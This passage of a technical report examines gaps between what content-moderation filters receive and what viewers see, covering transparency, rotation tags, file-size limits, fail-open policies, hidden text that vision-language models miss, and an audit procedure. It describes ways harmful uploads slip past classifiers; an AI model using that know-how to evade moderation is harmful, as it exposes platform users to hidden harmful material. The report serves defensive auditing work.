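Dropping the alpha channel can cause wrongful blocks, as with the artist's invisible sketch, but it can also remove a visible shape. Some simple icons store the same black in every pixel and use only the alpha channel to draw the outline, so without that channel the classifier receives a black rectangle. If resources allow, an operator could score both the stored colours and a flattened copy. If only the stored colours fail, the harmful content may be invisible to viewers, so the operator could send the picture to a human reviewer instead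 of blocking it automatically.

Yi and colleagues found the same mismatch in video with transparency, where models that ignored the alpha channel received a different picture from the one people saw. As defences, they propose placing every frame on a black background before the model receives it, as many players do, or checking each frame's alpha channel and flagging unusual patterns, such as transparency in the middle of a scene that should be solid.

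The first proposal addresses the cause directly, but a platform should use the background of its own player, which may not be black. The second would need careful tuning on a service with many stickers and animated titles, where transparency in the middle of the frame is normal. A platform can also avoid the problem by converting uploads to a format without transparency, such as ordinary MP4. If it publishes the converted version and the filter checks that same version, the filter receives the same colours as the viewer.

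### Rotation and colour profiles

Many cameras save a photograph in the sensor's orientation and add a tag that records how to rotate it for display. If the browser applies the tag but the moderation pipeline ignores it, the viewer sees the picture upright while the classifier receives it sideways.

People who work with images every day can easily miss tags that call for rotating or mirroring a picture. The software used in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), a study of commercial image generators, ignored them. An audit found such tags on 121 of the 726 pictures in the test collection, or 17%, and on 28 of the 100 used in the pilot experiments. The researchers switched to one shared loading function that follows the tags at all 13 places where the code opened an image, and repeated the affected work. Their collection was not a sample of social-media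 uploads, so the share on a platform could be quite different.

A file can also contain a *colour profile*, which defines the exact colours its numbers stand for. A program that ignores the profile may display the picture duller or more vivid than intended. ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* did not vary colour profiles, so their results cannot be used to estimate the effect on a classifier.

### Checking and serving the same copy

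A platform can close several of these gaps by re-encoding each upload. The server decodes the file, rotates the image upright, applies the colour profile, flattens any transparency and saves the result as a new file. The filter checks this new file, and the platform serves only that file to users. If the server's decoder misreads an unusual file, users see the same misread image that the filter checked.

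Many services already do much of this work. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky's camera originals had a median size of 12.2 megapixels, but the median fell to 1.2 megapixels when they added copies that had passed through Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp. A platform that already makes such copies would mainly need to run the filter on the copy instead of the upload.

The filter still shrinks the new file and may still skip frames, so the fix doesn't close the gaps from those steps. The browser and the filter may also use different JPEG decoders, but on a clean, ordinary file the difference should be as small as the one Beneš and colleagues measured.

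Re-encoding also loses some quality. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) found that saving street scenes at a JPEG quality of 20 out of 100 made a model mislabel large areas, including the road, although the compressed and original pictures still looked similar to human viewers. Even light compression made models somewhat worse at detecting objects. An operator should therefore choose a high quality setting and measure the filter's accuracy on re-encoded pictures. Saving as PNG avoids further loss but makes photo files much larger.

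*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) shows that newer compression methods based on neural networks can change the meaning of small details. They can produce a sharp, convincing number that is wrong, whereas heavy JPEG compression makes the number hard to read, which warns the viewer not to rely on it. If a platform re-encoded uploads with a neural method, the filter and the viewer could both receive a picture that the user never posted.

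The platform can also lose features that its users value. Adobe's *Animated GIFs not playing or delivered as static images in Dynamic Media*, a support page for an image-delivery service, explains that the service's standard image address always turns an animated GIF into a still picture. Customers who want the animation have to use another address, which delivers the original file unprocessed. A platform that allowed such an exception would reopen the gap between what the filter inspects and what people see, for the files that have the most frames to check. It would be better to re-encode animations with a tool that keeps every frame, although this takes more computation and often produces larger files.

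Transparency involves a similar choice. If the server flattens the balloon sticker onto white, every viewer sees what the filter checked, but in dark mode the balloon sits in a white box. If the server keeps the alpha channel, the filter has to check the sticker on more than one background. The server can still erase the colours stored in fully transparent pixels, which doesn't change what viewers see and would have prevented the wrongful block of the artist's sticker.

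## What happens to files a filter cannot take in full?

Moderation services limit the size of the files they accept, so a photo that one service accepts can be too large for another. A 14 MB photo is within the limits of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, but it exceeds Microsoft's limit of 4 MB and the 12 MB limit given in Sightengine's *FAQ / Image Moderation*. For Rekognition, Amazon's image and video analysis service, *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* gives a limit of 15 MB for images that the service reads from Amazon's storage and 5 MB for images that the customer sends directly.

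When a file exceeds a limit, the service may check only part or none of it, and the platform still has to decide whether to publish it.

### Documented limits for images

A dash in the table means that the provider's page gives no figure.

| Service | Largest file | Pixels | Recommended minimum | Formats and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 MB | – | – | Text and images, no audio |
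| Google Cloud | 20 MB | – | 640 × 480 | JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP, PDF and others |
| Alibaba Cloud | 20 MB | Up to 30,000 a side, 250 million in total | 200 × 200 | JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP, AVIF and others; 3 seconds to download |
| AWS (Rekognition) | 15 MB or 5 MB | At least 80 a side | 640 × 480 | JPEG and PNG |
| Sightengine | 12 MB | At least 8 a side, up to 64 million in total | 300 × 300 | – |
| Microsoft | 4 MB | 50 to 7,200 a side | – | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WebP |

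A service's limit on request size can be lower than its limit on file size. Google accepts 20 MB files, but a single request can hold only 10 MB, so a customer has to put a 14 MB photo in online storage and send Google the address.

Limits also change. Alibaba Cloud's *Synchronous moderation API of Image Moderation 2.0*, last updated in December 2024, limits images to only 16,384 pixels per side and 167 million pixels in total. An operator that based its upload checks on those limits may now be rejecting images that the service would accept.

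When a picture or an object in it is smaller than recommended, the customer usually gets an ordinary verdict rather than an error, but the verdict is less reliable. Rekognition accepts an image 80 pixels wide, though AWS warns that it may miss more inappropriate content in images smaller than 320 by 240. AWS also recommends that the smallest object in a picture measure at least 5% of the shorter side, which is 45 pixels in a picture of 1,600 by 900.

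Moderation API accepts videos of up to 100 MB and 10 minutes, while Rekognition accepts up to 10 GB and 6 hours. But Rekognition takes only MP4 and MOV files with H.264 compression. Many phones can record in a newer format, HEVC, and the customer would have to convert those videos first.

### From rejection to silent skipping

An error, such as the one Google returns for an oversized image, is the easiest outcome to handle because the customer knows the file got no verdict.

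A service may instead shrink the file. When a customer asks Google to read the text in a picture of more than 75 million pixels, Google resizes the picture first. The customer gets a result, but resizing may have made small lettering unreadable.

Other services check only the first part of a file, such as the first frame of an animation. Microsoft's *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation* describes a check that reads at most 1,000 characters of the text in an image. A screenshot of a full page can easily contain 3,000 characters, so the check would miss two thirds of the text.

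The hardest outcome to notice is when a filter skips part of a file without reporting it, because the customer still receives a normal result. According to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos*, the service judges individual frames and ignores the soundtrack, so a black screen with an explicit soundtrack would get the same rating as a silent one. Alibaba's service checks only the last image in an ICO file, an icon format that can hold several pictures.

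For each category, OpenAI's endpoint lists whether the score applies to text, images, both or neither, so customers can find out what it skipped. For the still from the war film, the lists for hate and harassment are empty. A program should test these lists rather than look for scores of exactly 0, because an unchecked category can have a nonzero score. In OpenAI's own example, the harassment score is 0.0012 even though the category wasn't checked.

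### What the customer's code does with an error

The provider usually returns only an error, and the customer's code determines what happens to the upload. Microsoft's C# and Python samples for its image service print that the analysis failed, then stop. OpenAI warns that a result can contain an error in place of scores. Most of its sample programs stop when they find an error, but the Ruby version prints the result.

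One line in Microsoft's C# sample looks up the severity for each category and prints 0 if the response has no entry for that category. On Microsoft's scale, 0 means safe, so a missing rating looks the same as a safe one. This does no harm in a demonstration, but a developer who copied the line into a live filter could publish pictures that the service had never rated.

Misleading error messages can also cause trouble. In 2024 a developer reported in *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* that OpenAI's service returned a rate-limit error for a text of 6,000 characters but accepted the same text with one character fewer. A rate-limit error normally means the customer has sent too many requests and should try again later. Here, waiting didn't help, and a program that kept retrying would never have received a verdict.

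### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose someone posts a photo of a lost dog on a neighbourhood website. The website's storage is slow, so the photo takes five seconds to download, but the moderation service times out after three. The website can *fail open*, which means publishing the photo unchecked, or *fail closed*, which means holding it back until the filter or a person has checked it. Failing open is better for the dog's owner because the neighbours can start looking at once, but in the same conditions the website would also publish a picture of a mutilated dog.

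Security engineers generally treat failing open as a flaw. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, designers typically choose it to keep a product working and to save on administration and support. MITRE says that, at the least, it gives administrators a false sense of security. The choice is harder in moderation because holding back lawful posts also does harm.

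Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day, its filter fails to check 0.5% of them, and 0.2% of those are harmful. Failing open would publish 10 harmful posts a day, and failing closed would delay 4,990 lawful ones. If q is the harmful share of the unchecked posts, H the cost of publishing one harmful post and D the cost of delaying one lawful post, failing closed is the better choice when

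H / D > (1 − q) / q.

With q at 0.2%, the right-hand side is 499, so the platform should hold the posts if it considers one harmful post worse than 499 delays. That comparison is easy to accept if the harmful post shows a killing and the delay lasts a few minutes, but it's much less obvious for mild nudity and a delay of three days.

The share of unchecked files that are harmful probably also depends on why the check failed. Uploaders choose the size and format of their files, so a platform that publishes oversized files unchecked gives people a reason to send harmful material that way. They have little influence over an outage at the provider, which affects all uploads alike. The case for failing closed is therefore strongest when a file is too large, too long or in a format the filter can't read. In a long outage, failing closed would stop all posting, so a platform might reasonably publish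 posts from long-standing users and check them afterwards.

### Oversized requests at a web firewall

A web application firewall, which checks requests to a website for attacks, has the same problem with requests that are too long. Amazon's firewall, AWS WAF, inspects only the beginning of the body of a request, which carries form entries or uploaded data. The limit is 8 KB for some AWS products and 16 KB for others, where customers can raise it to 64 KB for an extra charge (AWS, 2024). If the firewall lets a request through, the website receives all of it, including the part the firewall did not inspect.

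Customers can choose how each rule handles an oversized request. With "Continue", the firewall inspects only the part within the limit. In an example from AWS, a rule looks for a common type of attack in a 9,000-byte body, and the firewall checks the first 8,192 bytes but not the last 808. The other two options skip the inspection. "Match" treats the request as if it met the rule's conditions, and "No match" treats it as if it didn't. "Match" therefore blocks an oversized request only if the rule's action is to block. If the action is to allow, the firewall lets the request through.

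Customers who write a rule in AWS's web console must pick one of these options. For those who use other tools, the default is "Continue", so they can end up with partial inspection without choosing it. AWS recommends explicitly allowing only the large requests that a website needs and blocking the rest.

Moderation services would do well to copy the compulsory choice, because a developer who receives only an error may not realise they have a policy to decide. "Continue" would suit long texts and videos better than compressed photos, because a filter can assess the first part of a text or video, but the first part of a compressed photo may show only a strip along the top.

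The firewall can also miss content below a documented limit. AWS notes that requests in a format called gRPC skip the rules for inspecting bodies, though all other rules still apply. AWS's *CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026) describes flaws in how the firewall inspected requests that arrive in several pieces. On one product, the firewall could miss part of the body of a specially made request. AWS added a setting that collects the pieces before inspection and recommended that customers review it. Operators of moderation filters should test their filters' limits with real files as well as read the documentation.

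### Text longer than the classifier's input

Text classifiers have a maximum input too. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small models that detect attempts to manipulate an AI system through its input. They take at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words. If the surrounding software cuts a 2,000-token text to fit, the classifier scores only the first quarter. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

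A threat that begins at the end of one segment and finishes in the next may look harmless in both. Overlapping the segments fixes this for short passages. If each segment holds W tokens and shares o of them with the next, the number of segments for a text of L tokens is

n = (L − o) / (W − o), rounded up.

The 2,000-token text needs four segments without overlap. With a 64-token overlap, it needs five, and every passage of up to 64 tokens appears whole in at least one segment. Overlap doesn't help a filter catch meaning that builds up over several pages, just as checking single frames doesn't help it catch a harmful sequence.

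Commercial services usually set their text limits in characters. Microsoft's *Text Operations* and Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?* both give a limit of 10,000. But Microsoft's service for checking an image together with its text accepts only 1,000 characters of text, so an operator who shortens a 3,000-character caption to fit should also send the full caption to the ordinary text check.

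### Reducing the number of unchecked files

The simplest remedy is to accept only uploads that the filter can check in full. The survey company Alida accepts larger images than it can screen. Participants can upload images of up to 60 MB in its newer surveys and 20 MB in its older ones. Alida offers to screen images with Rekognition before they appear in reports, but only up to 5 MB in one region and 15 MB in the others. It tells customers about this mismatch, but not whether reports show or hide the images that are too large. Rekognition's own limits are 5 MB for images sent directly and 15 MB for images read from Amazon's storage, so Alida could probably raise the lower limit to 15 MB by submitting images through that storage.

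A lower upload limit rejects lawful files. If that is unacceptable, the platform can make a smaller copy for the filter, ideally the same re-encoded copy it publishes.

Splitting works for video as well as text. Moderation API advises customers to cut long videos into segments of ten minutes or less. With the default settings, it checks 60 frames of an hour-long video split into six segments, or only one a minute. The operator can also extract the soundtrack and send it to a separate service. In 2024 Huawei Cloud offered audio moderation for files of up to 200 MB alongside its video moderation.

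Retrying may work after a time-out, but it won't help if the file is too large. If downloads keep timing out, Alibaba suggests letting its service read the picture directly from Alibaba's storage.

The platform can queue the remaining files for human review. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each of the 5,000 unchecked uploads in the earlier example, the queue takes about 42 hours of work a day, or six people working seven hours each. Rekognition can automatically send reviewers low-confidence results or a random sample of results. Files that returned an error have no result to send, so the customer's code would probably have to add them to the queue.

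Whatever the platform chooses, it should record for every upload whether the filter checked all, part or none of it, and why. The provider's bill is a poor substitute for this record, since at least one provider, Alibaba, charges only for successful requests. AWS recommends testing a new firewall rule in a mode that only counts the requests it matches. A moderation team could likewise count oversized files before it starts holding them back.

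There are no public figures on how often uploads go unchecked on any platform. The 0.5% in the example is an assumption, and the real share could be much lower or higher. A platform that kept a complete log could publish its own figure without revealing which limits caused the failures.

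## Can a filter receive the right picture and still miss what people see?

A well-known AI-generated picture shows smartly dressed people on a busy city street at night. Seen from across a room, the arrangement of their clothes spells OBEY. *Hate in Plain Sight* opens with this picture as an example of the kind of image that moderation filters nearly always misjudge when the message is hateful.

Preprocessing rarely causes these misses. Shrinking and compression remove the smallest details first. The word is the largest thing in the picture, so it survives in almost any copy that reaches the classifier, but the classifier recognises only the street.

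### Coarse and fine detail

A picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, which is how JPEG encodes it. Wide waves make up coarse detail, such as large bright and dark areas, and narrow waves make up fine detail, such as hair, brickwork and sharp edges. The *spatial frequency* of a pattern is the number of waves in a given width. In the street picture, the letters have low spatial frequencies, while most of the detail that identifies the pedestrians has high ones.

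For a viewer, the width that matters is an angle. At a distance D, a pattern that repeats every w has a frequency of about

f = πD / (180w)

cycles per degree of the field of vision. People with good eyesight can make out patterns of up to roughly 50 cycles per degree, and they are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree.

Suppose the street picture fills a large monitor, with texture that repeats every half millimetre and letter strokes that repeat every 40 millimetres. From half a metre away, the texture has a frequency of 17 cycles per degree and the letters 0.2, so the viewer mostly notices the street. From three metres, the texture is at 105 cycles per degree, which is too fine to make out, and the letters are at 1.3, where the eye is much more sensitive. A thumbnail one sixth as wide has the same effect as standing six times as far away. Squinting also makes the letters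 easier to see, because it blurs the texture.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched ten people look for hidden letters, digits and Chinese characters. All ten squinted or moved back without being told to, and identified about 99% of the characters. When each picture appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60%, so someone scrolling quickly may miss a hidden pattern.

The device may matter as well. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 114 people to judge whether posts were harmful, without telling them that some pictures contained hidden words. For words formed by slight changes in brightness, 89% of judgements made on phones were correct, compared with 68% on desktop computers. Only 17 people used a desktop, though, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

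### Hidden and open versions of the same symbols

For *Hate in Plain Sight*, three members of the research team examined 1,860 AI-generated scenes and agreed by majority vote that 1,571 of them contained a recognisable slur, slogan or hate symbol. They noticed the message at once in 1,031 of these and found it in the other 540 only with help, such as blurring or shrinking the picture.

The team then ran the 1,571 images through six moderation classifiers and asked nine vision-language models whether each image was hateful, offensive or inappropriate. The best classifier, Q16, flagged 24.5% of the images with symbols and 20.9% of those with words. The best vision-language model, LLaVA-Next, flagged 9.0% and 10.2%, and it reached those rates only when given step-by-step instructions for finding hidden patterns.

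Even these rates probably overstate how well the filters detect hidden hate. The researchers also tested harmless images with a hidden digit, and Q16 flagged 17% of them and LLaVA-Next 9%. Both filters flagged hidden hate only slightly more often, which suggests that something in the scenes other than the hateful content triggered many of the correct verdicts.

A low detection rate could also mean that a filter doesn't recognise the symbols at all. To check this, the researchers also tested the filters on the same messages shown openly. The table gives the share of messages flagged by eight of the filters.

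| Filter | Open symbols | Hidden symbols | Open words | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 2.6% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft, image only | 12.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft, image with text | 43.6% | 0.2% | 21.7% | 0.2% |
| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% | 69.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.1% | 1.7% | 73.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 4.3% | 87.0% | 3.0% |
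| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 2.3% |

All four commercial services also missed most of the open versions, so an operator who relies on them has a more basic problem to fix first. OpenAI's result was expected because its endpoint does not check images for hate. Only Microsoft's check of images with text flagged enough open versions for its drop on hidden versions to be useful evidence about the effect of hiding.

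The drop is much more informative for the vision-language models, most of which flagged the open versions. GPT-4o's perfect score is misleading, because the researchers had discarded any message that GPT-4o did not classify as hateful. Gemini 2 was not used to select the messages, and its flagging rate for symbols still fell from 90% to 4%.

The models also failed when they only had to name the hidden shape. GPT-4o identified 6.5% of the symbols and 7.4% of the digits, and no model identified more than 9.5% of the digits. Naming a digit is harmless and requires no knowledge of hate symbols, so excessive caution or ignorance of those symbols can't explain the result.

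Unusual lettering explains only a small part of why a model misses words that people can see. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B read every word printed in black on white. It read 74% of words made of objects such as seashells, but only 0.6% of words formed by the arrangement of a whole scene. People who knew the scenes contained words read 96% of them.

*Hate in Plain Sight* traces the failure to the vision encoder, often a version of CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe only the obvious scene. When the researchers compared CLIP's outputs, images of the same scene clustered together regardless of the message they contained.

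### Blurring and shrinking

If fine detail distracts the model, removing it should help. *Hate in Plain Sight* tested a range of simple changes to the pictures, and the best was a blur followed by *histogram equalisation*, which strengthens a faint pattern by spreading a picture's brightness values over the full range from black to white. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 0.03 to 0.70 and Q16's from 0.21 to 0.82.

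These are large gains, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the blurred images. The 17% for Q16 comes from unblurred images. A filter that flagged every blurred image would have a detection rate of 1, so the gains alone don't show that the method is fit for use.

Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, filled part of this gap by testing the same kind of images, some of which hid harmless digits. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of harmful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Filters that applied one fixed change to every picture reached about 60% at most, where guessing gives 50%. These filters used CLIP, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to measure false alarms before adopting a blur.

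Shrinking the picture is even simpler. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models on 112 pictures with hidden words or objects. At full size, no model recognised more than 5.4% of either kind when asked directly. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored between 91% and 100%.

However, if a model didn't find the hidden content, the researchers asked again and named the right answer, for example by asking whether a particular word was in the picture. Every picture contained something hidden, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The hints can't explain the whole gain, because models given hints with full-size pictures still scored below 11%.

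Later results on the same pictures are much lower. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the 56 pictures with hidden text, and the best commercial model scored 34% after the pictures were shrunk. Two human readers, who were allowed to squint, recovered the text in only 36% of the pictures on average. The near-perfect scores in *SemVink* were therefore probably due in large part to the hints.

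Shrinking the picture can also make results worse. When Chen and Soydaner followed the *SemVink* procedure with a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, its score fell from 17.0% at full size to 2.7% at 64 pixels. They suggest that such a small picture gave the model's encoder too little information.

### Models released in 2026

Uploaders already use hidden text to get past filters. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 examples from a live moderation pipeline. Most are profile pictures with web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into the scene. The collection is better evidence of a practical problem than images made for an experiment, though it doesn't show how common such pictures are.

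The researchers asked people and models to transcribe the text, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their similarity to the correct text. Six people scored 98.6. The table gives the models' scores at full size and at two reduced sizes.

| Model | Full size | One eighth as wide | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
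| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |

Poor reading in general can't explain this. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that current models, including GPT-6 Astra, score between 93.7 and 98.1 on ordinary text in pictures, which is close to human level. Chinese script isn't the whole explanation either. Nearly all the profile pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, but on the Latin letters alone, Claude scored only 33, Gemini 29 and GPT-6 Astra 21.

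GPT-6 Astra failed completely on 947 of the full-size pictures, but in 561 of these cases it answered that it could not read the text or view the image. Claude and Gemini never did this at full size, and each returned an empty answer more than 430 times. "Cannot read" is more useful for moderation because an operator can treat the picture as unchecked and hold it back, whereas an empty answer looks the same as a clean result.

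Peng and colleagues also used an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find out why shrinking sometimes helps. Raising the contrast barely changed the score (26.4 before, 25.9 after). Blurring the picture at full size raised it to 39.3. When they limited the picture to 64 tokens, a stronger blur raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine detail is therefore a major cause of the failure and low contrast probably isn't, though the number of tokens may also matter.

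The output of the model's encoder does contain evidence of the hidden text. A simple classifier trained on that output could tell artificial pictures with hidden text from matching ones without it, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. An operator might use such a detector to send suspicious pictures to a reviewer, but nobody has yet tested it on ordinary uploads.

Training can close much of the remaining gap. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a copy of itself that also received a shrunken view and the correct text. Its score on full-size pictures alone rose from 26.5 to 88.6, while its score on a test of reading documents fell by about three points. The method worked badly on another model, Ministral 3-3B, which scored 12.5 with it and 48.1 with ordinary training on correct answers. Because every picture in the benchmark contains hidden text, these scores don't measure how often a trained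 model would report text that isn't there.

The weakness extends beyond hidden writing. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on twelve kinds of task that involve piecing together a whole from scattered or altered parts, such as an animal from sparse black-and-white patches. The best model scored 29.7%, while seven people scored 66.4%. On ordinary animal photographs, the models averaged 78.4%.

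### Several sizes at once

Even when an operator has closed every preprocessing gap, so that the filter receives what people see, a person and a model can draw different conclusions from the same pixels. A model may also need the picture at more than one size to pick up everything a person would. Closing the gaps is still necessary, because a classifier can't recognise a caption that never reached it.

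No single reduced copy works for symbols of every size, because the blur and equalisation that expose a large symbol also destroy small lettering. When Tu and colleagues applied them to small characters printed plainly on white, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%. *SMSP* therefore gives the model the original and three copies, each shrunk and stripped of fine detail to a different degree. The table shows how well Qwen3-VL-8B recognised hidden characters of three sizes when it received the original with one copy or with all three.

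| Copies added to the original | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reduced | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| Moderately reduced | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Mildly reduced | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

The method helped commercial models too, but less. On characters hidden in realistic scenes, GPT-5.2 improved from 3% to 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5% to 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4% to 42%. On hateful images, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70% and GPT-5.2 only 27%. In all of these tests, Tu and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the picture contained something hidden. In moderation, that isn't known in advance, and they did not measure how often the models would report a hidden pattern in a picture without one.

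The original image has to stay in the set with the copies. On a test of factual questions about ordinary pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.5% normally, 46.5% with the original and the copies, and 5.0% with the copies alone. The four images used almost three times as many input tokens as one image, but the running time rose only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

Chen and Soydaner's filter makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one and several that separate figure from background. It learns how much weight to give each version for a given picture, then compares the result with a library of known slurs and symbols. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a similar system trained on the original version alone. The filter caught 95.9% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones.

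All the harmless images contained hidden digits, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be quite different. The system also did worse on families of symbols that were not in its training data. An operator can add a new symbol to the library without retraining the system, so it suits a platform that already keeps a list of known symbols better than one looking for new slogans.

A filter could sensibly start by checking each picture at the sizes the platform displays. A profile picture may fill the screen on one page and appear as a tiny icon beside every comment, where a coarse pattern stands out. But each extra view, like each extra video frame, is another chance for a false alarm. Sending pictures to a human reviewer when the filter's verdicts conflict would limit wrongful blocks, but the reviewer needs to see the small version too. At full size, the annotators for *Hate in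 Plain Sight* initially missed the message in about a third of the hateful images.

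## How can a filter's view be audited against what people see?

Most preprocessing gaps can't be detected from a list of verdicts. A "safe" verdict looks the same whether the filter checked one frame of a forty-frame sticker or all forty. To find these gaps, an auditor has to save what the classifier received, record what people saw, and compare the two.

No published protocol appears to cover this whole comparison. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) comes closest by testing a moderation pipeline at several stages instead of only at its final decision.

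### An audit that starts before the classifier

Subasi and Chudziak examined MTikGuard, a published classifier meant to keep TikTok safe for children. It takes sampled frames and one block of text, which combines a transcript of the speech with the words on screen. They used 790 test clips to check whether the pipeline treats Vietnamese and English videos alike.

The pipeline cuts the text off after 64 word pieces, the word fragments that the model takes as input. The median English clip kept 76.2% of its text, and the median Vietnamese clip kept only 57.4%. Subasi and Chudziak attribute this difference to how the software splits words, because Vietnamese needed 6.9% more pieces per character and the amount of text did not differ significantly. That probably explains only part of the difference, since 6.9% more pieces would lower 76.2% only to about 71%. The Vietnamese clips in the sample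 probably also contained more text.

The same kind of comparison was almost useless at the final decision, because wrongful flags can occur only on harmless clips and some groups had very few such clips. The pipeline wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless clips in English and 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify. The gap is eight percentage points, but the researchers estimate that their test had only about an 11% chance of confirming a gap that size.

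Auditors have good reason to check the filter's input as well as its verdicts, because every upload provides evidence about preprocessing, while only harmful uploads, which are usually rare, provide evidence about misses. If five of 1,000 uploads are harmful, an auditor can measure very precisely how much of the material the filter inspected, but can learn very little about how often harm gets through.

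The study has limits as a model for a wider audit. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the pipeline from public material and did not test a live service. They checked the text input but not the choice of frames, and they did not compare the classifier's input with what a viewer sees. They also did not test whether a longer text limit would change any verdicts.

### The procedure

An operator, or an outside auditor with the operator's permission, could extend this approach to the whole pipeline:

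1. List every stage and its settings.
2. Prepare harmless test files.
3. Save the exact data that the classifier receives for each file.
4. Record the same files as the main apps and browsers display them.
5. Compare the two and log every difference.
6. Change one stage at a time and compare again.
7. Ask people to judge both versions.
8. Repeat after each software update.

Published studies have used several of these steps separately. This report combines them, and nobody has yet tested the full procedure on a live platform.

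An auditor should list the stages from the running software, because documentation can leave things out. For example, the paper that introduced MTikGuard gives no limit on text length, but Subasi and Chudziak found the 64-piece limit in the training code, where the developers had left it at its default. The auditor should record size limits, time-outs, library versions, the rule for choosing frames, the background for transparent pictures, the resizing method, the threshold and the rule for combining scores, as well as which errors make the platform fail open and which make it fail closed.

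Test files can be simple. A large number printed on each frame of an animation shows which frames reach the classifier. Lines of text in several sizes show how much detail survives shrinking, and an arrow pointing up shows whether the pipeline rotated the picture correctly. Patches of known colour, a partly transparent shape and a voice reading out numbers test for most of the other differences. The set should also include files just below and just above each documented limit.

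These files test what reaches the classifier. To test verdicts without harmful pictures, the operator can add a temporary stand-in rule, such as blocking any picture of a teapot. This is easy with a model like Nemotron, which applies a policy written in plain language. If the classifier has a fixed list of categories, the auditor can instead run an ordinary object-recognition model on the output of the same preprocessing. The teapots should be about as small and faint as the material the real rules cover, because a large teapot in the middle of the picture would stay recognizable through almost any pipeline.

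The auditor should save the classifier's input just before it enters the model, after all cropping and resizing. A preview like the one Trail of Bits recommends is useful for reviewers, but it may differ from that input if a separate program produces it with a different resizing method. If the pipeline divides a picture into tiles or sends several frames together, the auditor needs all of them, in order.

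Recording what people see takes more manual work. A file may look different in the platform's phone app than on its website, and in light mode than in dark mode. A picture can also appear both as a thumbnail in a feed and at full size. Screen-recording software samples the screen and can skip frames too, so the auditor should check the frame numbers printed in the recording before attributing missing frames to the pipeline.

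To find the cause of a difference, the auditor can change one stage at a time, as *SysNoise* did with decoders and resizing methods. Replacing a stage with a realistic alternative is better than removing it. When Subasi and Chudziak replaced the video with blank frames, the gap in wrongful flags between the language groups disappeared, but only because the classifier flagged every clip. A few control files with known verdicts would reveal this kind of failure.

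Some problems appear only when the auditor changes two stages together. Suppose a sticker has a small caption on its thirtieth frame, and the pipeline checks only the first frame, heavily shrunken. Checking every frame at that size won't reveal the problem if the caption is too small to read, and enlarging the first frame won't either, because the caption isn't on it. The auditor should therefore finish with a run in which every stage is as close as possible to what viewers get.

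To test with people, the auditor can follow the shuffle test by Cao, Guo and colleagues, in which a separate group of 22 people rated each form of the material. Separate groups are useful because someone who has watched the full clip may recognise harm in a single frame that would look innocent to someone who hasn't.

Operators have reason to repeat the audit after an update, because even a new version of a JPEG library can change the pixels. If the operator keeps the test files and saved inputs, a program can rerun most of the comparison and alert someone when the data changes. An operator who uses an outside provider should also run the test on a schedule, because the provider may change its service without notice. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial text moderation services, acknowledges that their performance may vary over time.

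### Measuring coverage

*Frame coverage* is the share of displayed frames that the filter inspected:

frame coverage = frames inspected / frames displayed.

Frame coverage can mislead when frames stay on the screen for different lengths of time, so an auditor should also calculate *time coverage*, the share of display time taken up by the inspected frames. Suppose the balloon sticker shows its first frame for two seconds and each of the other thirty-nine for a twentieth of a second, for a total of 3.95 seconds. A filter that checks only the first frame has a frame coverage of 2.5% but a time coverage of about half. If the artist moves the long pause to the last frame, the filter's frame coverage stays the same but its time coverage falls to 1.3%.

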